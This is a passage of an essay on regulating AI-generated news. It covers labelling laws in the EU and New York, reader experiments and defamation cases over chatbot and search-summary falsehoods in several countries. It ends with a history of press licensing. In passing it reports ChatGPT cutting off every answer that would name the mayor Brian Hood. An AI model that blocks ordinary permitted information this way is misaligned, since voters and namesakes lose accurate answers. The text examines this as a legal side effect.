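Both parts of the exemption are weaker than the Swedish rule. A company can hold editorial responsibility, so no individual has to put their name to the text. The Act also does not define how thorough a review must be. The imaginary site could avoid labels by paying someone to read each item for two minutes, and a less scrupulous site might argue that a glance at the headline was enough. A regulator would have to decide case by case whether a real review took place, probably without having observed it.

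It is also unclear whether the duty covers assistants. ChatGPT's answer to one user may inform that person about a matter of public interest, but it is doubtful that OpenAI has "published" it. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Chatbot users probably know this already, and the disclosure does not show them whether an answer is reliable.

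### New York's FAIR News Act

A New York bill later dropped its original, stricter rule on human review. The version that Senator Patricia Fahy introduced in July 2025 would have banned the publication of largely machine-made news without prior review by a human worker who had authority to reject or change it. The text from the New York State Senate required a label even after that review and barred news companies from using AI to dismiss workers or cut their hours.

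Legislators removed the review requirement and the job protections before passing the bill in June 2026. The votes were 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it, and news outlets had not reported a decision by late November.

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) covers news content available in New York that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The publisher must put a conspicuous label at the top, or read one aloud at the start of an audio item. Content eligible for copyright registration doesn't need a label.

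That exemption depends on copyright law. American copyright protects only human authorship, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. According to US Copyright Office guidance from that year, typing a prompt is generally not enough, but a person can hold copyright in creative changes to a machine's text or in the way it is arranged. An editor who carefully checks an article and approves it unchanged has therefore probably not made it eligible for copyright, while one who rewrites it in a livelier style without checking any facts may have. The table compares the two laws on this point.

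| How the text came about | EU AI Act | FAIR News Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote it and nobody read it | Label | Label |
| Software wrote it and an editor approved it unchanged | No label, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Probably a label |
| Software wrote it and a person creatively rewrote it | No label, on the same condition | Probably no label |
| An assistant composed it for one user | Unclear | Unclear |

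The European test is closer to what a reader needs to know, because it depends on whether anyone took responsibility for the content. An advantage of the New York test is that merely glancing at an article would not satisfy it. Neither law stops an unread article from being published, though Fahy's first version would have.

### The critics and the sponsors

Opponents of the New York bill object most to the state telling news organisations what to print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal group, said in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that the label would force publishers to take a position in a public controversy about AI. Governments can more easily require disclosures in advertisements, he said, because American courts give commercial speech less protection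 than editorial work.

Rottman was also worried about enforcement. The state attorney general could ask a court for an order against unlabelled content without proving that it had injured anyone. He thinks this could let a court halt publication and give politicians a way to punish critical reporting. The order would forbid breaking the labelling rule, so a publisher could normally comply by adding a label. But a newspaper that denied using AI would have to print something it believed to be false or hold the story back while it argued its case.

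The penalties are $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill does not state whether each unlabelled article is a separate offence. A site with 10,000 unlabelled articles could owe almost $50 million for one day if each counts separately, but might owe $1,000 if not.

Another complaint is that the meaning of "substantially" is unclear. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, is sympathetic to regulation but asked whether an article would need a label if a reporter had used AI for research or to polish the grammar. In the Senate debate, George Borrello, a Republican, raised the same problem and warned that the bill could violate the First Amendment. He also feared politically motivated cases.

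Fahy replied that spelling checkers and similar help would not count, and that articles eligible for copyright would be exempt. Her main argument was about trust. She told the Senate that soon after she introduced the bill, a website with no named directors or sources reported that it had already passed. She thought AI had clearly written the story. Her example illustrates the harm well, but also the bill's weakness, since a site that hides its owners is unlikely to label its articles and would be hard to take to court.

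Unions made a different case for the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, pointed out that newsrooms can change or ignore their own published AI rules whenever they like. This argument applies best to established newspapers, which the state can find. Russell and colleagues' study gives it some support, since hardly any of the machine-written newspaper articles they checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

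The bill is partly a response to harm and partly a measure for workers. Its stated findings cite "ample evidence" of false and plagiarised AI content and a strong public interest in preserving human news work. Four entertainment and news unions backed it. Their position resembles that of the London journeymen, who gained guaranteed work from the printing decree of 1637, but the New York bill lost its job protections before the vote. Newspaper and broadcasting associations opposed the bill, so established publishers evidently did not see it as a good way to burden automated competitors, perhaps because the label would also apply to their own articles.

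Hochul's record makes it hard to predict whether she will sign the FAIR News Act. The Post-Journal wrote in June that she was likely to, because in December 2025 she had approved a law requiring labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements. But in November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers might be wrong. Two legislators had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and others. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports her objection that the bill covered artistic content not meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of news media includes "entertainment reports or programming", so she could raise a similar objection.

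### What labels do to readers

Experiments suggest that an AI label makes readers more suspicious of an article. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain by varying the labels on true and false headlines, some written by people and some by software. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

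In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2025) found a similar loss of trust among 1,483 Americans, who trusted news articles less when a label attributed them to AI but did not rate them as less accurate or more biased. Most of the effect came from people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work. The effect largely disappeared when the article came with a list of its sources, which suggests that legislators could require sources as well as a label.

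A publisher that discloses its use of AI in detail can lose readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared no disclosure, a single line and a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. Trust fell only with the detailed account, but readers checked sources more often with either disclosure. The experiment had only 40 participants, so its results are tentative, but more checking would be a benefit if it also happened outside the laboratory.

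A label may do less to protect readers from persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to AI, others saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed them. These were policy arguments rather than news reports, but the result counts against relying on labels to stop political sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

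Altay and Gilardi also found that people distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed AI had written the whole article with no human supervision. That assumption is unfair to a newspaper whose reporter used AI for a first draft, but it is accurate for a site that publishes AI text nobody has read. The European exemption therefore sensibly reserves the label for articles that match what readers think it means. New York's bill would put the same label on an article that an editor had checked line by line.

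However, an exemption gives publishers a reason to pretend that someone reviewed their articles. If readers trust labelled articles less, a publisher can gain by making this claim, and may find it cheaper to employ a sitting editor than a real one. Regulators could make this harder by requiring publishers to record who approved each item and when. If one editor had approved 10,000 items in an eight-hour shift, the record would show an average of less than three seconds for each.

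## Could publishers of automated news be sued for false statements?

A responsible editor gives an injured person somebody to sue, but a court also needs a rule for deciding who should win. Defamation law provides that rule for false statements that damage someone's reputation. Judges developed it for material that one person had written and another had usually read before publication.

Suppose an automated news site reports that prosecutors have charged a councillor with fraud, but the software has confused her with the woman they actually charged, who has the same name. Nobody at the site read the article before it went online, and 3,000 people in the councillor's town have seen it. The councillor's chances of winning if she sues depend heavily on the country.

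### The wrong Artemus Jones

In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, an English newspaper, printed a comic sketch about holidaymakers in Dieppe. One of them was Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was there with a woman other than his wife. A barrister named Artemus Jones, who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, sued for libel. The paper said the writer had invented the character, but the barrister's friends testified that they had thought the article was about him, and a jury awarded him £1,750.

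The House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones*, reported in 1910. The judges considered what reasonable readers would understand and whom they would think of, not what the writer had intended. This strict liability suits automated news well because a court doesn't have to examine anyone's state of mind.

The councillor's case is even closer to that of Harold Newstead, a hairdresser from Camberwell in London. The *Daily Express* had reported the bigamy trial of another Harold Newstead from Camberwell. The Court of Appeal decided that a report could be true of one man and still libel the other. The hairdresser won, but the jury awarded him only one farthing, a quarter of a penny.

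English judges were more lenient towards people who only distributed publications. In 1885 the Court of Appeal held that a newspaper seller was not liable for a libel he did not know about and had no reason to suspect. Mudie's, a large lending library, could not use this defence in 1900 because it had missed the publisher's notices asking for a book to be returned. One of its directors testified that it was cheaper to risk an occasional lawsuit than to pay someone to read the books. An operator publishing 10,000 items a day without reading them could make the same calculation.

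The modern version of the defence, in the Defamation Act 1996, covers people who took reasonable care and were not the author, editor or commercial publisher. The automated site is the publisher, so it can't use the defence. The company that supplied its language model might try to use it, but it is unclear whether that company is the "author", which the Act defines as the originator of the statement. Inforrm, a British media-law blog, considers who publishes an AI-generated statement one of the hardest questions in this area.

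### Sullivan and Gertz

American law was similarly strict until 1964. In 1960, *The New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained several small errors, including the number of times police had arrested him. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who oversaw the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued although the advertisement did not name him. A jury there awarded him $500,000.

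The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v Sullivan*. It held that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The justices feared that critics of government would otherwise keep quiet about things they believed but might not be able to prove in court. In 1968 the court said that a publisher is reckless if it had serious doubts about a statement and printed it anyway.

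The court later extended the rule to public figures, but in *Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974) it declined to do the same for private people. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a Leninist. The court let each state choose its own standard for private claimants, as long as the standard required some fault. Most states chose negligence. The court also ruled that these claimants had to prove their losses unless they could show actual malice.

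These standards all depend on what a person knew or how carefully a person behaved. When software wrote an article and nobody read it before publication, a court has to ask instead what the operator knew about the software.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects American websites. It bars courts from treating an online service, or anyone using one, as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post because the company moderated its message boards. Anyone who helped create the information, even in part, counts as a provider of it and is not protected.

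No source reported that the councillor faced a charge. The software composed that claim, so it is hard to see who else provided it. AI companies could still argue that a model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's request. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have both said it does not cover generative AI, although their opinion does not bind a court.

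The protection is more plausible when a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a page it links to. A site that gets its articles from another company's model could also argue that the model's developer provided the text. That argument would probably fail if the site had requested the article, chosen its subject and published it, since a court could find that the site had helped to create the information.

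Section 230 still protects Google and Facebook when they only link to the false article. So if the councillor could not find out who ran the site, she might have nobody to sue in the United States.

### Walters v OpenAI

The court in *Walters v OpenAI* did not have to decide whether Section 230 applied, because OpenAI did not rely on it. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had given it. After more questions it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the real lawsuit contained no such accusation, and he never published the claim.

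Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no detailed explanation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*). On 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds (quoted at length on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read repeated warnings about errors, and knew that the model's information stopped before the lawsuit began. This reasoning would not help the automated site much, because the councillor's neighbours saw an ordinary news article with no warning and had no experience of the software behind it.

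Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes. Cason replied that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", since no amount of care could satisfy it. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Cason treated him as a public figure, partly because of his large audience, and held that OpenAI's considerable efforts to reduce errors ruled out actual malice.

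The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Benesch, an American law firm, read the decision as a sign that courts are sceptical of such claims for now. But the case is a poor test of what would happen to a site with thousands of readers, because the statement had only one reader, who did not believe it, and the claimant had no losses. Eric Goldman's blog harshly criticised the lawsuit but also pointed out a problem with the negligence standard. OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry's standard of care, so it will usually meet that standard, while smaller companies may not.

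Before the ruling, AEI, an American think tank, suggested that public figures might find it futile to sue AI companies but could win against journalists who recklessly copied a chatbot's falsehoods. An automated news site falls between the two, because it publishes to the world as a journalist does, but nobody there decided to copy anything.

### Wolf River and Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to have suffered real losses. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The sources linked in the overview concerned other solar companies. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts as a result, and it asked for at least $110 million. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will not have to prove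 actual malice. The court had not ruled on the merits by the end of 2025.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has got further in Delaware. He sued Google in October 2025 over answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a well-known white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but said ordinary precedents were enough to decide this first stage.

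One of Starbuck's theories is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, which would be strong evidence of actual malice. He says he learned this from the chatbot. Calvert (2026) singles out this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because nobody yet fully understood what the software could do.

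A chatbot's description of its own programming is weak evidence, because it can make that up as easily as a false criminal record. Google's internal documents would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now seek them. He had brought a similar case against Meta, whose chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, but he later dropped that case. The Delaware ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge but leaves open whether it can win.

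### Google's own words

German courts have been more willing to hold AI companies responsible. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 in a case brought by two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam", to searches for the name of one company's online shop. In January 2026 the AI overview for that search began with "yes", described dubious practices and subscription traps, and gave users advice on dealing with them. One of its main sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

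The publishers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was running a search engine. Germany's highest civil court had previously held that search engines generally have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because, unlike a list of links, it summarised and evaluated the results in its own words, and because only Google controlled the algorithms. The overview had also connected the publishers to businesses that none of the linked pages connected them to. The judges added that people don't need overviews to use the internet.

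Their best argument was that the publishers might have nobody else to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claim, so a court could not order them to stop. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, there might be nobody liable for a falsehood that took some investigation to detect.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a publisher is liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that the overview would be far less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

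The facts partly explain why this looks like the opposite of *Walters*. Riehl had received repeated warnings and distrusted the answer, while the Munich judges considered an ordinary person reading a confidently worded answer above a list of search results. The *Walters* reasoning will become less convincing as people rely more on assistants for news. Inforrm makes a similar point about users who treat AI answers as authoritative despite disclaimers.

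The ruling is only an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and it awarded no damages. The judges rejected two of the publishers' complaints, including one about an alleged link to a debt collector, which the publishers had not shown to be false. They also left open whether Google must check an overview only after a complaint, because Google had received complaints in this case and had not checked. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal, so the decision was not final.

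Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, found the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory was not entirely new in Germany, though. In LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court had already issued an injunction against xAI over a post by its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The post listed Campact, a campaigning association, among organisations that depended on government money. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence that it had. The judges held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account. Anyone on X could read the post, so it resembles automated news more closely than a private chatbot conversation does.

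A third ruling favoured Google. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that AI overviews had mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court decided on 1 June 2026 that Google was not using the trademarks itself. The overviews largely repeated the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. *KI Flash* (2026), by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, treats the Berlin and Munich decisions as compatible because both courts asked whether users would see the text as a search result or as Google's own statement. Trademark law uses a different test from defamation law, so the Berlin case is only a rough guide to defamation. But the comparison suggests companies can reduce their risk by keeping summaries close to their sources.

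### The councillor in three countries

In England, the Defamation Act 2013 would require the councillor to show that the article had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. An accusation of fraud published to 3,000 local readers would probably be enough. She would not have to prove that the site was careless. The site would then need a defence, and it could not prove that there were grounds to suspect her, because the evidence concerned someone else.

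English law also protects publishers who reasonably believed that publishing a statement was in the public interest. The site would struggle to use this defence because nobody there had read the statement or formed a belief about publishing it. Its operator might claim to believe that court news serves the public, but a judge would probably ask whether the operator believed that about this article. The claimant would have a good case if she sued within a year and could afford lawyers.

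A German court could act faster. The councillor could ask for an injunction without proving fault, and the site would have to show that its report was true. German courts also expect journalists who report a suspicion to have some evidence and to ask the person suspected for comment. In LG Augsburg (2026), for example, a Bavarian court upheld an injunction in a dispute over such reporting. An automated site that never contacts anyone would struggle to meet these duties even when the suspicion it reported was correct.

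She would have to prove fault to get damages in Germany, and if the only harm was to her reputation, the violation would also have to be serious. She might also be able to use the EU's data protection law to have inaccurate information about her corrected. The Munich publishers could not, because that law protects only human beings.

She would be most likely to lose in the United States. As an elected official, she would have to prove that the report was false and, by clear and convincing evidence, that the site published it with actual malice. Malice would be hard to prove because nobody at the site knew the report was false or doubted it, and the Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself.

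Her best argument would be that the operator knew the software invented criminal charges and still published its output unread. The court has also held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. Unlike OpenAI, a site that had done nothing to reduce errors could not point to such work in its defense. But no American court appears to have accepted this argument for automated news, and the operator could reply that most of its articles were accurate.

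The American rule also gives publishers an incentive not to review articles, because an editor who reads an article, doubts it and publishes it anyway is easier to sue than one who never reads it. That made little difference when a person had to write every article, but an automated site can publish thousands without anyone having a chance to doubt them.

| | England | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
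| Must the councillor prove fault? | No | Not for an injunction, but yes for money | Yes, knowledge or recklessness |
| Who must prove whether the report is true? | The site | The site | The councillor |
| Other main hurdle | Serious harm to reputation | For money, usually a serious violation | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Likely result | Damages and an order not to repeat the claim | A quick injunction, possibly money | She probably loses |
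| If an assistant told only one user | She probably loses on serious harm | An injunction is possible | She probably loses |

If the software had accused the councillor's neighbour, a private person, the American result could be different, because in most states he would only have to prove negligence. To avoid Walters's mistake, he could call a newspaper editor to testify that reporters normally check a criminal charge with the court or the police before naming anyone.

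### Damages, injunctions and replies

The councillor could win her case and still not get a useful remedy. Damages can compensate her for lost work or distress, but they may arrive years later, and an anonymous operator may never pay them. Paying damages also does not inform her neighbours that the story was false.

German courts issue injunctions more quickly. The Hamburg court issued its order less than seven weeks after the Grok post appeared, and the Munich judgment came about four months after the publishers' first recorded search. English judges rarely stop an alleged libel before trial if the publisher intends to prove it true, although they can forbid repetition afterwards. American courts traditionally refused to issue injunctions against libel. Some now forbid people to repeat a statement that a court has found false, but others still see this as an unconstitutional prior restraint.

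For most people, a prompt correction may be worth more than either. English law encourages this by letting a publisher who admits a mistake offer a correction, an apology and compensation. Judges often reduce the damages for publishers who do this early. Some American states limit the damages a claimant can recover if the publisher retracts the statement or the claimant never asked for a retraction.

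A right of reply goes further because the injured person chooses the words. France gave people named in newspapers a right to reply in 1822, and Germany included one in its Imperial Press Act of 1874. Claimants do not have to prove the original statement false, so the procedure can be fast and cheap. The US Supreme Court rejected a compulsory right of reply for newspapers in 1974.

Germany's right of reply now covers websites with journalistic and editorial content. It is unclear whether a site without journalists or editors would qualify. If not, an automated site would be exempt from a duty that applies to the newspapers it copies. Legislators could avoid this by basing the duty on what a site publishes rather than how the content is produced.

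Even then, a reply would reach few of the original readers. Visitors to France's automated sites view relatively few pages, so many would never come back to see it. Other automated sites may also have paraphrased the article, and the councillor would have to find each copy and send a separate demand.

An assistant has no page to print a reply on, but the company could show one whenever somebody asked about the councillor. Google's overviews changed in a similar way during the Munich case, when they began to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. A company that stores conversations could also notify the users who had received the false answer. That would be more precise than any newspaper correction, but the company would have to search people's private conversations.

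### Obeying an order when every answer is different

When a newspaper loses a libel case, its editors know which sentence they must not print again. An AI assistant composes a new answer each time, so deleting a libelous answer does not prevent it from repeating the claim in different words.

Google told the Munich court that the disputed overviews had already disappeared because machine learning had revised them. The judges thought the risk of repetition remained, because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again and had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. The order forbids the false claims as they appeared in the January overviews, and German courts generally apply such orders to reworded statements with the same essential meaning.

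Companies can comply in several ways, each with a drawback. They can turn off AI answers for searches about the claimant, which is reliable but also blocks accurate information. They can have a second program check each answer for the name and the accusation together, which blocks less but will miss some rewordings. They can also add a correction to the model's input before it answers. Retraining the model may make the error less likely but cannot rule it out.

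Suppose people ask an assistant about the councillor 5,000 times a year, and the false charge gets past the company's filter once in every 1,000 answers. Each of the five resulting false answers could breach the order. The maximum fine in the Munich order is €250,000 per breach, so the fines could total up to €1.25 million a year. The actual total would probably be far lower, because German courts impose these fines only when the company is at fault. A company that had installed a good filter and fixed each failure promptly might pay nothing.

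German courts therefore issue the order regardless of fault but consider fault when deciding whether to punish a breach. This makes the order workable when a company cannot guarantee that its system will make no errors. English courts treat breach of an injunction as contempt and could similarly consider a company's precautions when choosing a penalty.

An automated site has an easier task because it can delete the article and put the councillor's name on a list for human review. It still has to stop its software from writing the same story again from another site's copy.

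### Strict liability, negligence and silence

Judge Cason rejected strict liability partly because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company was. But English newspapers have worked under strict liability for more than a century and stayed in business. They employ lawyers to read risky stories, buy insurance and sometimes pay damages. The comparison is weaker for AI assistants, because a newspaper chooses whom to write about, while users may ask an assistant about anybody.

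Negligence can be hard to prove because the claimant has to find out how the software works and pay an expert to explain what a careful company would have done. Courts may also accept the industry's usual practice as reasonable even when the whole industry is careless. According to reports in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China applied a fault standard when a user sued over a chatbot's false answer about a university campus, and the user lost.

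The main argument against strict liability is that companies could withdraw their products. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could remove AI overviews in Germany if higher courts uphold the Munich ruling. Chatbot companies have a harder choice because generated answers are their whole product, so some might leave countries that adopt the rule. Google made a similar argument at the hearing, but the judges found it had offered no evidence that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

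Publishers could also respond to the risk of being sued by not naming people, which has already happened on a small scale. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to name him. The block prevented the false accusation, but it also stopped voters from using ChatGPT to learn about a local politician, and it affected anyone else called Brian Hood.

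Automated sites would have a financial reason to do the same. A site might, for example, earn $2 in advertising from each crime story, and one story in 1,000 might accuse the wrong person. If one in a hundred of those people sued and won $20,000, the expected cost would be 20 cents a story, and the site would carry on. If half of them sued and won, the cost would be $10 a story, and the site would stop publishing crime stories. Readers would then lose 999 accurate stories for each false one. Paying someone $30 an hour to check each story for ten minutes would cost $5 a story, which is also more than the story earns.

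Readers might not lose much if those stories were copies of articles that newspapers had already checked. They would lose more if assistants refused to discuss candidates or officials, especially those who really had been charged with fraud. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of self-censorship in *Sullivan*. The danger is arguably greater with AI companies than with newspapers, because exposing a corrupt councillor can win a newspaper readers and prestige but gains an AI company almost nothing.

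Legislators could set different standards for different remedies. They could follow the German approach and require publishers to correct or stop repeating a false statement regardless of fault, but make them pay damages only if they were careless. A correction costs little, so the duty would give companies less reason to avoid naming people. For sites that publish articles no person has read, legislators could also treat publishing an unchecked criminal accusation against a named person as careless in itself. An operator could avoid that liability by checking those stories, and would not have to read everything.

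Liability could also increase after a complaint, which would help claimants even under the American actual malice rule. Courts generally judge actual malice by what a publisher knew when it published, so a complaint about an article already online may come too late. But an assistant arguably publishes again each time it answers, and after a well-documented complaint the company can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the claim. The company would need a complaints system that worked better than the one the Munich publishers encountered.

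But people can complain only about statements they know about. The councillor would probably hear about an article that 3,000 of her neighbours had read. If an assistant gave the same false answer to 3,000 people separately, each of them might decide not to vote for her, and she might never learn what they had been told.

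## Could automated news publishers be licensed or registered?

Defamation law does little for people who never learn of a false statement about them or cannot find out who published it. A government that licensed automated news publishers would know who they were before they published anything, and could close the ones that misbehaved. England licensed its press until 1695, when Parliament let the system lapse.

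### Why England stopped licensing the press

Parliament restored licensing in 1643. A year later, John Milton argued in *Areopagitica* that truth would beat falsehood "in a free and open encounter". He also had practical objections. Licensing had failed to stop a weekly royalist newsbook, the kind of publication it was meant to prevent. Licensers would have to be learned and sensible, but such people would hate reading whatever pamphlets arrived, so he expected the job to go to people who were ignorant, careless or after money.

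Automated news would give a licenser far more to read, since one site could publish 10,000 items in a day. A modern licenser could use software to read them, but officials would still have to decide what the software should reject. Milton's faith in open debate is harder to apply to assistants such as ChatGPT, because pamphleteers could read and reply to their rivals, while only the user sees an assistant's answer.

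Milton supported some regulation of the press. He approved of an earlier order requiring printers to register their names, and thought the authorities could burn libellous books that appeared without a registered name.

In December 1694, John Locke circulated a memorandum against the Licensing Act among his friends in Parliament. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, quotes his main argument that people should be free to print whatever they could say, and should answer for both in the same way. Locke compared gagging a man in case he talked sedition to imprisoning everyone who might one day commit treason. He also complained that the Stationers' Company overcharged scholars for badly printed classics.

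A Commons committee recommended renewing the Act in January 1695, but the House refused. When the Lords put the Act back into the bill, the Commons drew up eighteen reasons for rejecting it, which Locke's friend Edward Clarke presented on 17 April. The first was that the Act had failed to stop seditious printing and set no penalty for it, so offenders had to be punished under the ordinary law anyway. Most of the others were about trade. For example, customs officers could not open a packet of books unless a Stationer and a scholar were present, but they could not know that a packet contained books until they opened it.

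A few of the reasons concerned liberty. The Act banned "offensive" books without defining the term, and MPs pointed out that books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive if James II had kept his throne. They also objected that officials could search people's houses at any hour. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

Historians disagree about whether Parliament meant to free the press. Deazley believes the Commons cared mainly about the Stationers' monopoly, and the list of reasons supports him. Hannah Barker, a historian of newspapers, describes two other explanations, that the government was busy with other matters or that licensing had stopped working. Robertson gives more weight to principle. When the Commons rejected a new press bill in 1699, one member reported the view that it was contrary to liberty to make anyone the judge of what was fit to publish.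 The Archbishop of Canterbury then proposed several milder bills without licensing, which also failed. Complaints about trade probably did most to end the Act, while arguments about liberty helped stop Parliament from reviving it.

The Act's expiry date also mattered because it let the Commons end the Act by refusing to renew it. Repealing a permanent law would have required the Lords and the king to agree as well.

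### What changed after 1695

Newspapers multiplied after the lapse. England had no provincial newspapers before it, more than 20 by the early 1720s and more than 70 by 1800, according to Barker. In London, the *Post Boy* and the *Post Man* began publishing three times a week in 1695, and the first English daily, the *Daily Courant*, followed in 1702. By 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week, according to a thesis by Kazan. History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century* puts annual output at less than a million copies in 1690 and 14 million in 1780.

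The end of licensing cannot explain all of this growth, because England also had more people, frequent elections and several wars to read about. But Moira Goff, writing on early English newspapers, notes that unlicensed papers had also appeared when the Act lapsed between 1679 and 1685. That makes it more likely that licensing had held newspapers back.

England still controlled the press after it gave up prior restraint. Publishers could be punished for what they printed, and the stamp duty of 1712 made newspapers more expensive. Robertson describes how judges widened the law of seditious libel and Parliament passed a new law against blasphemy in 1698. In 1720 the government executed John Matthews, a 19-year-old printer's apprentice, for producing a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts.

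Licensing seems to have limited the number of newspapers without making them reliable. George Ridpath, who owned the *Flying Post*, argued in 1696 that it even encouraged sedition. He wrote that licensers took so long that news went stale, so booksellers turned to profitable material that no licenser would have approved. Ridpath had an interest in publishing his own paper without a licence, but delays would do similar damage to a news site today. Nobody measured whether newspapers became less accurate after licensing ended in 1695, so the growth in titles cannot show whether readers were better informed.

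### Why broadcasters needed licences

By the time radio arrived, newspapers in Britain and the United States had been free of licensing for generations. Radio had no such tradition. Governments already licensed wireless transmitters, and stations could interfere with one another. American judges later cited the shortage of frequencies to justify treating broadcasting differently from print under the Constitution.

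*Near v Minnesota* (1931) established that a state could not close a newspaper because of what it had already printed. Jay Near's *Saturday Press* had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, and was also viciously antisemitic. A judge closed it under a state law that classed "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four, holding that the officials could sue for libel instead. The court allowed narrow exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

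An American regulator that withdrew an automated site's licence over false stories would be doing much the same as the Minnesota judge. The site's lawyers would still have to show that software-written text deserves the same protection as Near's writing. They could point out that people choose to publish it and others want to read it.

The court treated radio differently in *Red Lion Broadcasting v FCC* (1969). A preacher had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a Pennsylvania radio station, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply. The court upheld the order unanimously, reasoning that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so a station with a licence had duties to the people who could not get one.

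Five years later, in *Miami Herald v Tornillo*, the court unanimously rejected almost the same duty for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, had demanded space to answer hostile editorials. His lawyers argued that mergers and high costs had made it practically impossible to start a competing newspaper. The judges set out this argument at length but held, without mentioning *Red Lion*, that the government could not tell editors what to print.

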